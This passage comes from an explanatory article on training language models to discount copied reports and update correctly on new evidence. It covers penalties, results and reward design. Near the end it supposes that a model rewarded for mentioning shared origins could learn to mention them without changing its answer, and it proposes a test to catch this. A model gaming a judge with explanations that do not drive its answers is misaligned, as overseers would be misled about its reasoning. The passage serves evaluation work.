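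Qiu and colleagues report that the skill carried over to other versions of the flight task, to recommending hotels, and to web shopping with real products, where an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write. This is encouraging, but all these tasks involved inferring one person's tastes from a series of choices, and none included documents that contradict or copy one another.

### Training on matched transcripts

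In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues trained models to tell copies from new evidence. Their method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training, uses several versions of each case, whose correct answers are related in a known way.

In one of their cases, the question is whether a valve is open, and the prior probability is 65%. Ava has been right in 8 of 10 earlier measurements and Ben in 5 of 6. These records are too short to establish their true reliability, so under Bayes' rule each counts as 75% reliable, and a measurement by either one multiplies the odds by 3. Ava reports that the valve is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it without measuring anything. If Ben then also measures and finds the valve open, the correct answers are as follows.

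| Reports in the transcript | Separate measurements | Probability that the valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| Ava | 1 | 85% |
| Ava, repeated by Cleo | 1 | 85% |
| Ava and Ben | 2 | 94% |
| Ava, repeated by Cleo, and Ben | 2 | 94% |

Each case has 14 versions in all. Others add a measurement that contradicts the first, an irrelevant one, or a second measurement by the same person, which is worth slightly less than one by somebody new because both depend on that person's reliability. The training minimises a total of four penalties:

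total = task + 4 × invariance + 2 × update + order

- The task penalty is a proper scoring rule that compares the model's probability with the correct one in seven of the versions.
- The invariance penalty applies when the model's log-odds change between two versions with the same evidence, such as the first two rows of the table.
- The update penalty applies when new evidence changes the log-odds by the wrong amount. Ben's measurement should add the same 1.1 whether or not Cleo has repeated Ava's.
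- The order penalty applies when the same reports in reverse order get a different answer.

Huang and colleagues used all four penalties to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 cases, three times each. For comparison, they trained other copies with the task penalty alone. They then tested all the copies on cases that differed from the training cases in subject, wording, length of the chain of reports, or other respects. The table shows the results with the task penalty alone, then with all four.

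| Measure | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the response to new evidence (log-odds) | 0.68 → 0.40 | 0.75 → 0.41 |
| Average drift after eight repetitions (log-odds) | 1.01 → 0.09 | 1.11 → 0.12 |
| Extra response to a new measurement over a copy (1 is correct) | 0.03 → 0.78 | 0.07 → 0.77 |

The error in responding to new evidence fell by 41% and 44%, and the drift fell by 91% and 89%. A drift of 1.01 moves a probability from 50% to 73%, while a drift of 0.09 moves it only to 52%.

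The last row of the table shows that the fully trained models still respond to new evidence, so their lack of drift doesn't come from ignoring reports altogether. It compares two transcripts in which the same person reports the same result, once by repeating an earlier report and once after making a new measurement. The copies trained on the task alone hardly distinguished the two. The fully trained models gave the new measurement most of the extra weight it deserved, and their errors on single pieces of new evidence stayed about the same as before.

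Huang and colleagues also simulated a loop in which a model's answers came back to it as other people's reports, repeated more often when the model was more confident. After three rounds, the fully trained models had drifted less and responded more accurately to a fresh measurement. On average, their errors were 65% to 91% smaller, depending on the model and the measure.

The comparison is imperfect because none of the seven versions in the task penalty contained a repeated report, so the comparison models never practised on one. Much of the benefit may come simply from including repeated reports in the training, and a model trained on the correct probability for all the versions might have done about as well. The update penalty, or at least the extra versions that come with it, does seem to matter. In a single run with Qwen, adding both to the invariance penalty cut the error in responding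 to new evidence from 0.59 to 0.41.

The method also worked less well with unfamiliar numbers. On new cases similar to the training cases, Qwen's error in responding to new evidence fell from 0.56 to 0.05. When the priors and measurement records had values not included in training, Qwen's error fell only from 0.98 to 0.87, and Phi's from 1.04 to 0.90. The probabilities themselves became slightly less accurate. The models may have learned how to respond to particular numbers more than how to calculate with any numbers.

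All the cases are artificial yes/no questions, and every prompt states which reports are copies. Huang and colleagues found that a simple program could read the prompts and calculate every answer exactly, so a formula is better than a trained model for cases like these. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could already do similar calculations without special training. Such training would be most useful if it helped with ordinary documents, which no simple program can interpret, but nobody has tested whether it does.

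### What a reward for judging dependence would need

Developers would need training cases where they know the origin of each report, so that they can calculate the correct answer or at least tell which reports are copies. For medical papers, trial registration numbers often identify the study. For news, developers could use agency credits and matching text, but text matching misses reworded stories. Developers could also write their own documents, some from separate observations and others by rewriting one report. They would have to avoid giving the rewritten documents a shared style, or the model would learn to recognise the style instead of the shared origin.

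The mixture of training cases matters too, because if every repeated report is a copy, a model can do well by discounting all agreement. Suppose that in half the cases the reports share an agency, as in that version of the minister's resignation, and in the other half they come from separate inquiries. The table gives the expected Brier score for four ways of answering, where lower is better.

| Answer | Shared agency | Separate inquiries | Average |
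|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 or 0.94, according to the origin | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

With this mixture, always hedging and always counting every report score equally badly, and only a model that identifies where the reports came from gets the best score. A model that can't tell the two kinds of case apart does best by answering 0.72, which is wrong in both. That answer is reasonable when a reader can't know the origin, but if the documents reveal it and the model fails to notice, the model will have learned from the scoring rule to split the difference. Training therefore has to include cases in which the origin is easy to find, and developers should check for answers that cluster between the two correct values.

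The tests should use natural documents on subjects and from publishers that the training left out. These have no exact posterior, but the Brier score can be calculated without one. A developer could collect the articles available before a disputed event was settled, have people trace their origins, and score the model's probabilities against what happened. The events would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model might have learned the outcome in training.

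Finally, someone should check whether the model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. GPT-5.5 could recognize that two papers come from the same trial and still count them as independent support. If a judge rewarded explanations for mentioning shared origins, a model could learn to mention them without changing its answer. One test is to replace "all three outlets rely on one agency" with "all three outlets made their own inquiries" partway through the explanation, then let the model finish. If the model uses its explanation, the answer should rise from about 0.5 to about 0.94. Changing the same fact in the documents should change both the explanation and the answer.

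Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the models from the flight task, using the models' internal states instead of their written reasoning. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, they trained simple classifiers to read a model's estimate of the user's preferences from the numbers it computes. The version of Gemma trained on the Bayesian program's guesses agreed with the program's recommendations 84% of the time, and the version trained on right answers agreed 69% of the time. Transferring the first model's estimates into the second raised the second model's agreement, but not to the first model's level. When the researchers inserted new estimates into the first model, its recommendations only partly followed them. So even a model that gives nearly ideal answers may base them only partly on the beliefs that researchers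 can find in it.
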